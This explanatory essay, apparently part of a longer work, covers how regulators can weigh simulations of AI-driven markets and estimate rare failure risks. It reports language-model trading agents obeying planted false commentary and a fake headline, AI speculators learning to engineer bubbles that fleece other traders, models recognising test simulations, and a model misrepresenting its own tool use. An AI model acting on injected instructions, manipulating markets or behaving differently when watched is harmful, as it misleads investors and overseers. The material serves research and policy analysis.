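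Disagreement between models is useful even when nobody can resolve it. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) lists discovering that a result is not robust as one of the method's benefits. A regulator who learns that the threshold depends mainly on how AI agents react knows more than one who has seen only a threshold of 40% from a single simulation.

### Averages, ranges and weights

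A regulator who has to act before anyone has measured the crucial assumption will want to combine the models' predictions. The simplest way is to average them, which works well when the models' errors are largely independent and fall on both sides of the truth. For instance, the average of many climate models usually matches the present climate better than any single model does.

Averaging is misleading when models disagree about which of two different things will happen. The two invented teams' thresholds, 40% and 84%, average 62%, which neither team believes. A cap of 60% would allow a seizure if the first team is right, and would ban much harmless trading if the second team is right. Averaging also gives more weight to whichever model people have copied most. If four more teams borrowed the first team's code and also got 40%, the average would fall to 47% even though nobody had learned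 anything about the market.

Reporting the range, here 40% to 83%, hides less of the disagreement, but readers may mistake its ends for limits on the real threshold. If the real threshold is like one more draw from the pool that the models came from, it is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking, so the chance that it lies outside the range of N models is 2/(N + 1). That is 18% for ten models and 67% for two. The risk is greater when models share ancestry, because ten near copies may all give nearly the same estimate. A range can also be too wide, because a single badly built model can stretch it.

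The third option is to give more weight to models that have performed better. Climate scientists had good reason to do this when some models available around 2020 simulated faster warming than the historical record supported. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change stopped relying on the simple average of models for its main temperature projections and also used observed warming. Past warming is a relevant test because greenhouse gases drive both past and future warming.

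Weighting models by their accuracy is misleading when that accuracy was measured on an easier or different problem. The 1991 Kuwait fires would have favoured models in which smoke stays low, and the 2017 Canadian fires those in which it lifts itself, but neither involved a burning city. In the invented case, suppose the first team's simulation fits ten years of prices with half the error of the second's. Weights based on the inverse square of the error would be 80% and 20%, and the combined threshold would be about 49%. But those years had almost no AI trading, so the better fit gives little reason to prefer the first team's account of how AI agents react. A fairer test would have both teams predict how much a group of deployed agents will sell after a 5% fall, and base the weights on how accurate the predictions were.

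## A worked audit of two simulated AI-driven markets

Two simulations resemble the one in the invented case. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, September 2026) traced mispricing in a simulated market to language models that behave alike. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, October 2026) concluded that market-wide selling comes from automatic risk rules, not from reliance on the same AI model. A regulator who read only the abstracts might think one of the papers must be wrong.

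### A market that reads false commentary

Suppose a share is worth $120 and trades at $100. A trader who buys because of the $20 gap helps to correct the price. Ross and colleagues call this the corrective part of a trade. Everything else, such as a reaction to a trend or a gloomy headline, is the non-corrective part. When the non-corrective parts are correlated across traders, adding traders does not average them away, as with the 1,000 correlated agents earlier. If each has variance σ² and their average correlation is ρ, the variance of their average never falls below ρσ².

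To estimate this floor, the researchers gave 7 language models 64 trading scenarios with different price gaps, trends, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered each scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They removed the part of the answers that the price gap explained and compared the rest across all 21 pairs of models. The floor came to 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021. More capable pairs were more strongly correlated. Capability and a shared provider together explained about half of the variation between pairs, but a shared provider made no significant difference by itself.

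The researchers then built a market with one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Each 100-round run contained agents built on one language model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash), traders who bought and sold at random, and a market maker. When the information was accurate, prices tracked the true value more closely as the share of AI agents rose, for all three models. Each condition had five seeds (runs with different random events).

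In the next experiment, every agent read eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower figure. In markets with only AI agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with harmless commentary to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. Each condition was run with three seeds.

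### Twenty shares and automatic selling

Kohli, an independent researcher, simulates an investment app whose AI agents manage clients' money across 20 large American shares. Each agent assesses the shares, adjusts the client's portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades immediately. The agents are sets of rules, not language models.

Half of the agents hold volatility to a target. If a portfolio's estimated volatility is twice the target, the agent halves its shareholdings. In addition, 30% of agents halve their shareholdings once a client's portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak. All the agents estimate volatility from the same prices with the same method, so many of them sell on the same day. Their selling moves prices, which raises volatility and can set off more selling.

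Kohli measures damage as the market-wide fall that the agents cause over five days, and reports the fall that only the worst 1% of five-day periods exceed. Averaged over three seeds, this fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%.

Spreading clients across more AI providers did not help. Replacing today's lopsided market with ten equal providers changed the measure by 0.2% (95% interval about ±5 percentage points, six paired runs). But three changes to the automation together cut the measure by 63% (±4 points, 18 paired runs): giving agents different risk thresholds, spreading their trades over five days, and limiting their trading on busy days.

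This is because an agent whose opinion of a company falls usually sells its shares and buys another company's, which barely moves the market as a whole. The risk rules, by contrast, make agents take money out of shares altogether.

### Which failure, exactly?

Neither simulation can produce the seizure in the invented case. The market maker in the single-asset market always quotes a buying and a selling price, 0.5% apart. In the 20-share market, a formula that converts orders into price changes stands in for all investors other than the AI agents, so every order is filled. Kohli's program also advances a day at a time, so it cannot show a ten-minute stoppage. The failures these models can show are wrong prices and deeper falls.

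Ross and colleagues claim a mechanism in which greater capability makes models act more alike, which can make the whole system riskier. Kohli also claims a mechanism, but the paper's most useful claim is the comparison that staggering the automatic rules works better than diversifying the models. Kohli states that agents with 10% of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash by 8.58 percentage points, which a hurried reader could take for a forecast.

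### The programs and the agents

Kohli checks the program against the mathematics and publishes the code. At a loop gain of 0.95, for instance, an initial fall grows by a factor of 20.00 in the formula and 19.89 in the simulation.

Kohli reports an agent-caused fall at a 5% share of 1.41% in one experiment with three seeds and 1.95% in another with four, apparently under the same settings. The difference is more than two-thirds of the effect of tripling the agents' share from 5% to 15%. Kohli also finds that daily checks and instant trading make the fall 1.82 times as large as under older automated advisers that review clients monthly, but the margin is ±0.79, so the true ratio could be close to 1. The comparisons between policies are more trustworthy because Kohli runs both versions on identical random events, so luck largely cancels out.

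The other study describes seven models in its text but lists eight in an appendix, a discrepancy that anyone rebuilding the experiment would need to resolve. The 21 pairs also contain less information than 21 independent observations, because each model belongs to six pairs and one unusual model can shift all six.

A bigger problem with the 0.010 is that Ross and colleagues removed only the models' reaction to the price gap. If all seven sell a little when analysts turn pessimistic, the remainders will be correlated even if selling is sensible, and the researchers accept that non-corrective trades can be well reasoned. Averaging five answers probably also raises the correlation, because it removes random variation that a real agent acting on one answer would still have. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates,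 and the average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.59 for single answers.

The market experiment needs two further controls. In their appendix, Ross and colleagues attribute much of the agents' common behaviour to identical starting portfolios, because agents that begin with the same cash run out of it at the same moment. Real firms would not all start with the same portfolio, so the researchers could vary the portfolios and measure how much of the correlation remains. They could also replace the language models with a simple rule that takes 27.5% off the displayed value. If the rule produced the same pricing error, the experiment would still usefully show that AI agents follow false instructions, but it would not show that more capable models are more dangerous.

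Kohli's agents raise the opposite difficulty. Their rules are easy to read, but nobody knows whether deployed agents follow similar ones. An agent told to protect a client's savings might sell well before losses reach 15%, or hold because it expects the panic to pass.

### Stylised facts that come with the data

Kohli compares the simulated market with real prices from 1990 to 2022:

| Statistic | Real shares | No AI agents | 5% AI share | 15% AI share |
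|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index volatility per year | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 19.7% |
| Excess kurtosis | 9.4 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Correlation between shares, calm periods | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Correlation between shares, stressed periods | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation between the sizes of successive daily moves | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The match is good, but it was almost guaranteed. Kohli makes the underlying returns by joining stretches of real ones, about 20 days long on average, so the simulated market has realistic statistics before any agent trades. Those statistics are nearly the same with no agents as with a 15% share. A match is therefore about equally likely whether or not AI agents cause sudden market-wide selling, so it provides almost no evidence either way.

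Kohli instead concludes from the same figures that a supervisor who watched only volatility would miss the danger. That follows if the model is right, but volatility would be just as low in a market with no danger.

The single-asset market has no stylised facts to match, because its designers chose the asset's true value. The study's evidence comes from how the language models behave.

### A hold-out test inside the simulator

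Kohli also proposes a fragility index that supervisors could calculate from the agents' total trading, public prices and an estimate of how far trades move prices. To test it, Kohli generated 240 simulated economies with random settings, calculated the index from the first half of each one and used it to predict the agent-caused fall in the second half. Kohli fitted the relationship on 160 economies and tested it on the other 80, where the index explained 56% of the variation in the size of the fall (R² = 0.56). The agents' share of the market explained 23%, and the concentration of AI providers explained none.

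The 80 economies were not used to build the index, but they come from the same simulator as the rest. All 240 economies turn trades into price changes with the same square-root formula, and the index contains the same square root. Its success therefore shows only that it can predict falls in Kohli's simulated world. Removing the loop gain from the index left the R² at 0.56, so the test doesn't show whether selling causes more selling.

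The historical replays have a different weakness. Kohli adds AI agents to the actual daily returns from seven periods of stress, treating those returns as what would have happened without automatic selling. At a 10% share, the agents deepen the 2020 crash by 8.58 points (±1.12, three seeds) but make the 2008 trough 1.48 points shallower. Investors were already running volatility targets in 2020, on up to $2 trillion by one estimate Kohli cites, so the 2020 prices include some automatic selling, which the replay counts twice.

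The crash of October 1987 would provide a better test. Investors then had $60–90 billion under portfolio insurance, a strategy that sells automatically as prices fall. Kohli's price data start in 1990 and so omit the crash, although Kohli drew on studies of it for the rule that sells after a 15% loss. Kohli could set the agents' share and rules to match those of the portfolio insurers, predict the size and speed of the fall they caused, and compare the prediction with published estimates. A close match would support the account of automatic selling, though it would reveal little about language models.

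### How far selling moves the price

The formula that converts selling into a price change has a large effect on Kohli's results. The standard version moves the price in proportion to the square root of the selling the market has not yet absorbed, so four times as much selling doubles the fall, whereas a linear formula would quadruple it. A good deal of evidence on large orders supports the square-root version, but most of it comes from markets that are working normally.

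The choice between the square-root and straight-line laws hardly matters when the AI share is small. With a 5% share and risk rules on every agent, the agent-caused fall is 2.83% under the square-root law and 3.08% under the straight-line law. At a 20% share, the fall under the straight-line law is 10.52%. It would be only about 5.4% if it grew with the agents' share as it does in the main square-root experiments. A regulator planning for a large AI share therefore needs to know which law holds in a crisis.

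A note under one of Kohli's tables contains an even more important result. In one variation, trades move prices further when the market is volatile, because other investors pull back. Kohli normally limits this effect to a doubling. With a limit of three times, one of three simulated markets collapsed, with prices moving further and further from their underlying values. All three markets with the staggered rules stayed stable. Kohli reports in the main text that no AI share within the calibrated range makes the market explode. Both findings are true, but the one in the main text depends heavily on other investors' willingness to keep buying.

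Kohli varied many settings together across the 240 random economies but kept the square-root law in all of them, so they don't test whether the results depend on that law. Ross and colleagues use a straight-line law, so the two studies differ in their laws as well as their agents.

### Shared errors and shared difficulty

Both studies rely on the idea that language models make the same mistakes. But two models can fail together because a question is hard. Suppose each gets 80% of questions right. If they are independent and all questions are equally hard, both are right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they match on 68%. Now suppose half the questions are so easy that neither model misses any, and each model gets 60% of the others right. Each still scores 80% and is still independent of the other on every question, but they now match on 76%. An analyst who ignored difficulty would mistake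 the extra eight percentage points for evidence of a shared defect.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed two public collections of test results, covering 72 and 451 models. After they accounted for each question's difficulty, the correlation between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

In their second experiment, the correlation almost vanished when Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, because a question that every model in the group gets wrong looks hard. The correlation returned as they added models from other developers. A low correlation can therefore mean that the models are independent or that the sample is too uniform to show what they share. In the larger and more varied collection, clusters of models matched developers and families more closely than they matched any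 type of question, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the shared behaviour there is real.

Smaller studies disagree about how much correlation between models remains after such adjustments. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) found a median agreement score of 0.498 across several hundred models, but a correlation of −0.018 after adjusting for difficulty. In a fresh test of ten models, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained, with an interval from 0.039 to 0.093. In the study of rough numerical estimates, by contrast, a correlation of 0.69 remained after adjusting for errors that grow with the size of the quantity, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. Zinner counted right and wrong answers, while the numerical study measured the size and direction of errors. Trading is more like the numerical task, because the effect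 on a market depends on how much everyone sells.

Adjusting for difficulty helps show a regulator whether replacing some of the models would make any difference, but it would understate the danger. If every model sells because the news is hard to interpret, the price falls just as far as it would if they all had the same defect.

It also affects one of Kohli's numbers. Kohli assumes that 48% of the variation in the models' opinions is common to all providers, based on the floor that Ross and colleagues estimated (0.010/0.021). With that figure, Kohli's formula for the effective number of independent decision-makers counts ten equal providers as about three. If the common part were only 7%, close to Zinner's residual, they would count as about ten. In today's consumer market, where one provider has 80.5% of usage, the effective number would be between two and two and a half with either percentage.

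One study borrows the figure from the other, so the two are not independent evidence that language models act alike. Kohli's finding about market-wide selling depends much less on that figure, because the falls were no smaller when Kohli ran markets in which the agents' opinions were completely independent.

### Where the two accounts part

Both accounts imply that diversifying providers gives little protection when every agent receives the same false information. Kohli tested this by making the agents' expectations too pessimistic for five days. When this affected all providers, the market fell by an average of 1.22% over four seeds under today's provider shares and 1.28% with ten equal providers. Ross and colleagues expect the same, but each of their markets contained only one family of models, so they did not compare a uniform market with a mixed one.

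Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, showed one fake headline to three language models from different companies, and all three sold their whole position. In a simulated market of agents that made the same decisions, the headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents. This evidence is indirect, but if every model sells everything, a market that mixes them is unlikely to do much better.

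When only one provider fails, diversity does help. In Kohli's model, the same pessimistic error lowers the market by 1.05% if it affects a provider with 80% of the agents, but by only 0.19% if it affects one of ten equal providers. Kohli also finds that shared models lead to crowding in individual shares, and so does not regard reliance on a single model as harmless.

The two studies still disagree about whether models' similar judgement endangers the whole market when no false message is circulating and no provider has failed. Ross and colleagues think that it can, and increasingly so as models improve, while Kohli finds that it does not. The design of each simulation largely determines its answer. In a market with one asset, every shared opinion is about the whole market, because there is nothing else to buy. With 20 shares, agents that dislike one company can buy another, and Kohli mostly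 leaves the decision to get out of shares to the risk rules. The disagreement depends on how often AI agents lose confidence in shares in general and not just in particular companies, which neither study measures.

### Speculators that plan ahead

Neither simulation includes agents that try to exploit other traders, but a Wharton School study does. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with a few well-informed AI speculators, investors who buy because prices are rising, and traders with limited funds who bet against mispricing. The speculators learn by trial and error, like the Q-learning sellers in the pricing research, but they also have a planning module that predicts how today's trade will affect later prices.

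When good news arrives, the speculators buy more than it justifies. The price overshoots, the trend-followers buy too, and the speculators sell to them as the price falls back. The speculators do not communicate with each other. The scheme is hard to sustain because once a large bubble has formed, each speculator would gain by selling before the rest, and the others cannot easily punish one that does if no large bubble appears. In the simulations, the speculators sustain it by learning to respond when prices cross certain thresholds. This destabilising strategy emerges when trend-following is strong.

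Goldstein, who worked on the study with Dou and Yan Ji, defends this kind of experiment in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026). Goldstein argues that people may behave differently in a laboratory, but that AI agents are unlikely to because they do not know the difference. That is probably right for a simple learning algorithm but wrong for some language models, which often recognised the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. Even an agent that behaves the same everywhere can get different results in a different market. The pricing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues trained lost most of their collusive profit when they met unfamiliar rivals. Goldstein also points out that no data show which traders use which algorithms, so nobody can yet say how closely the simulated speculators resemble real ones.

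A related experiment by the same three researchers shows why an outcome isn't enough to infer a mechanism. Simulated speculators earned collusive profits when the market had little random trading and again when it had a lot, but not in between. In the first case, which Goldstein calls "artificial intelligence", they had learned to punish aggressive rivals. In the second, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity", a few bad experiences had put them off aggressive trading.

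Planning speculators would probably need a different remedy, because staggered risk thresholds would not stop a trader who wants the price to overshoot and might make trend-followers more predictable.

### Measurements that would decide between them

Researchers could start by swapping parts between the two simulations, as the Los Alamos group did in the dispute over nuclear winter. They could put language models into the 20-share market, let them hold cash, and run it with and without the automatic risk rules. Further evidence would have to come from the agents that firms use.

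| Measurement | Result if similar judgement is the main danger | Result if synchronised rules are |
|---|---|---|
| Give deployed agents the same bad news and a choice of 20 shares or cash | Most of the money goes into cash | Most of it goes into other shares |
| Switch off the risk rules in a test market | The fall hardly changes | Most of the fall disappears |
| Use models chosen because they trade differently, with the same risk rules | The fall shrinks | The fall hardly changes |
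| Sort brokers' records of AI sell orders on a bad day by what triggered them | Agents' own decisions account for most | Volatility and loss limits account for most |

The agents in the first row should receive real news as well as planted falsehoods, because the experiments so far mainly show how agents act when somebody misleads them. A regulator looking for the Wharton mechanism would need records that identify traders, and would check whether a small group repeatedly buys before trend-followers do and sells to them near the price peak.

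None of this would reveal the size of a crash. To estimate that, researchers would have to measure how far a given amount of selling moves prices on the worst days, and how many buyers withdraw. Exchanges already hold much of the necessary data, and these measurements would improve all of these models.

The hypothetical regulator could use the three studies now, but not to justify a 40% cap. Kohli's main experiments stop at a 15% AI share, and the single-asset market has no threshold at which trading fails.

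| Study | Possibility | Mechanism | Comparison | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Supported: AI agents can badly misprice an asset if all of them read the same false commentary | Partly supported: real language models followed the commentary, but the link between capability and market risk is weak | Not supported: no market mixed different families of models | Not supported |
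| Kohli | Supported: automatic rules can deepen a fall, and a market can collapse if enough other buyers withdraw | Supported only inside the simulation, because the agents are rules that nobody has compared with deployed ones | Supported inside the simulation: staggering the rules beats diversifying providers under every price law tried for the staggered rules | Not supported: the 0.56 and the crisis replays do not test the model against real AI trading |
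| Dou and Goldstein | Supported: planning speculators can learn to create and exploit bubbles | Supported only inside the simulation, and only when trend-following is strong | Not supported: Goldstein calls for new rules but does not compare any | Not supported |

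## Putting a probability on a failure when the model may be wrong

None of the three market studies gives a probability that a real market will crash, but a regulator deciding on a cap will want one. The easiest number to get is the failure rate in a simulation, such as the 90 seizures in 100 runs of the invented market at an AI share of 45%. Suppose every run includes a large sale, and a sale of that size has a one in three chance of happening during ten years with the AI share at 45%. The simulation then implies a 30% chance of a seizure in that time.

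The 30% is a probability for the real market only if the simulation is right. Running it 10,000 times instead of 100 would cut the sampling error in the 90% from about 3 percentage points to 0.3, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that every run shares. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, argue that treating simulation frequencies as real-world probabilities implicitly assumes the model's structure is perfect. They use the term "Big Surprise" for an important event that a model cannot produce. For example, many central banks used economic models with no financial sector, and those models may have been unable to produce a banking collapse like that of 2007–8.

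Climate scientists have explicitly allowed for such surprises. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that the global temperature in 2100 had only about a two in three chance of falling within the models' 90% range.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this kind of allowance. They were writing about catastrophes to which scientists assign tiny probabilities, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

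P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, so the reader has to estimate the other terms in the formula. The table applies the formula to a reassuring model and to the invented market.

| | Reassuring model | Invented market |
|---|---|---|
| Probability according to the model | 1 in a million | 30% |
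| Trust in the model | 99% | 20% |
| Probability if the model is wrong | 1% | 1% |
| Contribution if the model is right | 0.0001% | 6% |
| Contribution if the model is wrong | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Total | About 1 in 10,000 | 6.8% |

Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong multiplies the first estimate by about a hundred and cuts the second by more than three-quarters. Ord and his co-authors expected the objection that extra uncertainty could as easily lower a risk as raise it. They reply that almost any alternative to an extremely low estimate is higher, and that the reverse holds for extremely high ones. In the first case, 99% of the total comes from the chance that the model is wrong, so improving the model until its estimate fell to one in a billion would change the total very little.

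Ord and colleagues start from retractions of scientific papers to estimate how often arguments are flawed. One analysis estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This range is a lower bound on the share of flawed papers, since many are never retracted. Ord and colleagues also suggest asking separately whether the theory is adequate, the model built from it is adequate and the calculations are correct. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but left an important reaction out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4–8 they expected.

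Small chances of error also add up across the steps of an argument. A safety analysis for an American particle collider put the risk of one type of disaster below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk it reported.

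A regulator could put only 20% trust in the invented simulation even though the earlier calculation gave an 86% probability that similar AI agents would all stop buying at once. That calculation assumed that either this explanation or the one about lenders was right. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) warns that such probabilities offer little insight when none of the candidate models is useful. If the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that both explanations are wrong, the 86% falls to 43%. The simulation also has to get the strength of the agents' reactions and the number of bargain hunters roughly right. If the chance of that is about half, trust falls to about 20%.

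The 1% chance of a seizure if the simulation is wrong is harder to defend. The regulator could base it on how rarely markets have seized up for any reason, but those markets had few AI agents. The simulation could also be wrong because it is too mild. If lenders would cut off traders just as the AI agents stopped buying, the chance of a seizure might be 10% or more, even though the simulation had the wrong mechanism. Using 10% instead of 1% raises the total from 6.8% to 14%.

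### No failures in 3,000 runs

Suppose the team also simulates the market with an automatic pause in trading, and none of 3,000 runs ends in a seizure. The failure rate may still be above zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, recommends the rule of three, which Hanley described in 1983. If none of n patients has a complication, we can be 95% confident that the probability of one is at most about 3/n.

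The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3,000 runs without a failure put the 95% upper bound on p near 0.1%.

The yearly risk implied by a per-run rate depends on how much time each run covers. If each run simulates one trading day, a rate of 0.1% per run would give a 22% chance of a seizure over a year of 250 trading days. The team would need about 75,000 runs without a seizure to lower the upper bound on that yearly chance to 1%.

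The bound also applies only to the conditions the team simulated. Runs without a failure at a 20% AI share don't bound the failure rate at a 45% share, with another language model, or in a market that has lenders.

An upper bound can mislead a regulator who is comparing policies. If the team ran the pause 3,000 times and the cap only 300 times, and saw no seizures in either, the bounds would be 0.1% and 1%. The pause would look ten times safer only because the team had tested it more. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such conservative figures can lead to poor decisions, and they advise using all the available knowledge to make a candid estimate. Even priors meant to express ignorance give different estimates. If all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after 3,000 clean runs is 1/3,002, or 0.033%.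 The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives 0.5/3,001, about half as much.

The team can learn more from each run by using importance sampling, which means deliberately making failures more common and then correcting for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this method to harmful answers from language models. The researchers sampled answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweighted them to match the original, which let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The market team could simulate far more large sales than a real market would have and give each one less weight. That would improve the estimate of the simulated failure rate, but it wouldn't make the simulation more trustworthy.

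### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that their tests were too small to reveal. The researchers generated up to 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each query they measured p, the probability that a language model would give a particular harmful answer. Measuring p helps distinguish between queries that the model refuses, because some may be much more likely than others to get the harmful answer.

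They then converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it. Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1%. The line predicts that one in 10,000 will reach about 0.6%, and one in 100,000 about 2%.

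The main experiments used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

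Jones and colleagues drew the small and large sets from the same source and did not test what happens when users start asking different questions. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the method can greatly underestimate risk when the test lacks a rare type of input. On real prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest risk for all eleven language models they tried.

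Interaction failures pose a further problem because an AI trader's behaviour can become more dangerous as other AI traders join the market, whereas one user's query doesn't become more dangerous because a million other people have sent theirs. In the earlier example, an initial price fall of 3% grows to 4% at an AI share of 10% and to 6% at 20%. A straight line through those two points predicts a 10% fall at a 40% share, but the loop-gain formula gives a fall with no limit. Plotting 1 divided by the total fall would give a straight line that correctly reaches zero at 40%, but a team would have to know the mechanism to choose that plot, and the mechanism is what is in doubt.

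Larger groups of language models can also settle on a different choice from smaller ones. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations in which agents met in pairs and earned points if both chose the same word from two options. Larger groups were more predictable, and beyond a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the language model and the words. With one pair of words, agents built on Meta's Llama individually preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other, so someone who had tested only groups of up to five would have predicted the wrong word for larger groups.

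Extrapolation can sometimes work. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), the same type of curve described how strongly agents followed the majority in groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500. The majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly with group size. A team simulating a market could look for a similar regularity, but would still need evidence that it holds for groups larger than those tested.

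### Multiplying by a safety factor

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute propose a simpler method, which multiplies the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor to estimate the failure rate in deployment. They recommend a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and a larger one for a complex real-world system, but they don't give numbers.

Past prediction errors could indicate how far off a simulation's estimate may be. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had unreleased OpenAI models answer messages from real conversations and later compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the actual ones. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five, so a safety factor of five would have covered most of the errors. It would not have covered the worst error for GPT-5.4,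 where the predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. In those cases, the model used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

Engineers have similar records for machines. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compare calculated risks with later experience. By their reconstruction, the risk of losing a Space Shuttle crew before the 25th flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted at the time. Reactor cores melted 4 to 10 times as often as a pioneering safety study had predicted. For new systems, they suggest multiplying the calculated risk by about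 two under favourable conditions and by up to ten when engineers rush an unfamiliar technology into use. But they say these factors do not apply when the original analysis knowingly leaves out important sources of risk. The factors would therefore not apply to a market simulation that leaves out lenders.

The method also assumes that the simulation understates the danger. That is reasonable for a machine with hidden faults, but a simulated market seizure may itself be an artefact of the model, in which case the right factor is below one. Multiplying can also give an impossible probability, since five times the invented team's 30% is 150%.

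The method fails when the simulated failure rate is zero, because any factor times zero is still zero. The regulator could instead multiply the rule-of-three bound, which is 0.1% after 3,000 clean runs, so a factor of five gives 0.5%. But clean runs provide no evidence about a failure if the simulation leaves out the mechanism that causes it. Ord's formula handles this better because it adds a separate risk for the case in which the model is wrong. With 80% trust in the model and a 1% risk of failure if it is wrong, a simulated rate of zero still gives a total risk of 0.2%. Reid and colleagues warn against treating an absence of observed failures as evidence that none can occur, and recommend deliberately trying to cause them.

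### One number, a range or no number

The regulator in the invented example could report the result as a single probability of about 7%. This is easy to use and commits the regulator to a specific claim that others can criticise. But it doesn't show how much of the 7% comes from judgement, and reporting 6.8% would suggest a precision that none of the inputs has.

An interval shows more of the doubt. If trust in the simulation could reasonably be from 10% to 40%, and the risk of failure if the simulation is wrong could be from 1% to 10%, the formula gives a total risk between 3.9% and 18%. Both ends depend on the ranges the regulator chose and on the simulation's estimate of 30%. If the regulator published all three inputs with the interval, a critic could replace any of them and recalculate.

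The regulator could also refuse to give a number, which is sometimes sensible. Thompson and Smith think decision-makers should set aside a model that contains no relevant information, even if it is the best available. A number can also convey false confidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had co-written a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a disaster probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the physics or the calculation must be vastly larger than that. The published analysis gave no probability, but its conclusion that there was no significant risk still relied on some judgement of how unlikely a disaster was.

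A regulator has the same difficulty, because leaving the market alone is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when a choice is unavoidable, decision-makers have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. The earlier possibilistic reading, which is only that a seizure could happen, avoids false precision but doesn't help much with that choice.

Ord's formula can help even when an official is reluctant to give an estimate, because it can be solved for the probability that the simulation is right. Suppose the official insists that the chance of a seizure is below 5%, and accepts both the simulation's 30% and the 1% risk if the simulation is wrong. The official must then put the probability that the simulation is right below about 14%, and it is reasonable to ask why. For the invented case, I'd favour giving the interval with its inputs, since the whole range may fall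 on one side of the regulator's threshold for acting.

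## Deciding whether the evidence justifies action

The regulator in the invented case now estimates the chance of a market seizure over ten years at between 3.9% and 18%, with an AI share of 45%. No simulation can determine whether that is high enough to justify action, because the answer depends on how bad it would be to act unnecessarily or to fail to act when needed.

### Who decides how much evidence is enough?

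Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this judgement depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

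Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. The same finding may also inform many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of proof would suit them all. This division of labour is appealing in the invented case because officials, unlike modellers, answer to the public for how they weigh a crash against the benefits of AI trading.

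Rudner had anticipated the objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 7% has accepted the hypothesis that 7% is the right figure, and must have judged the evidence for it good enough. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about it.

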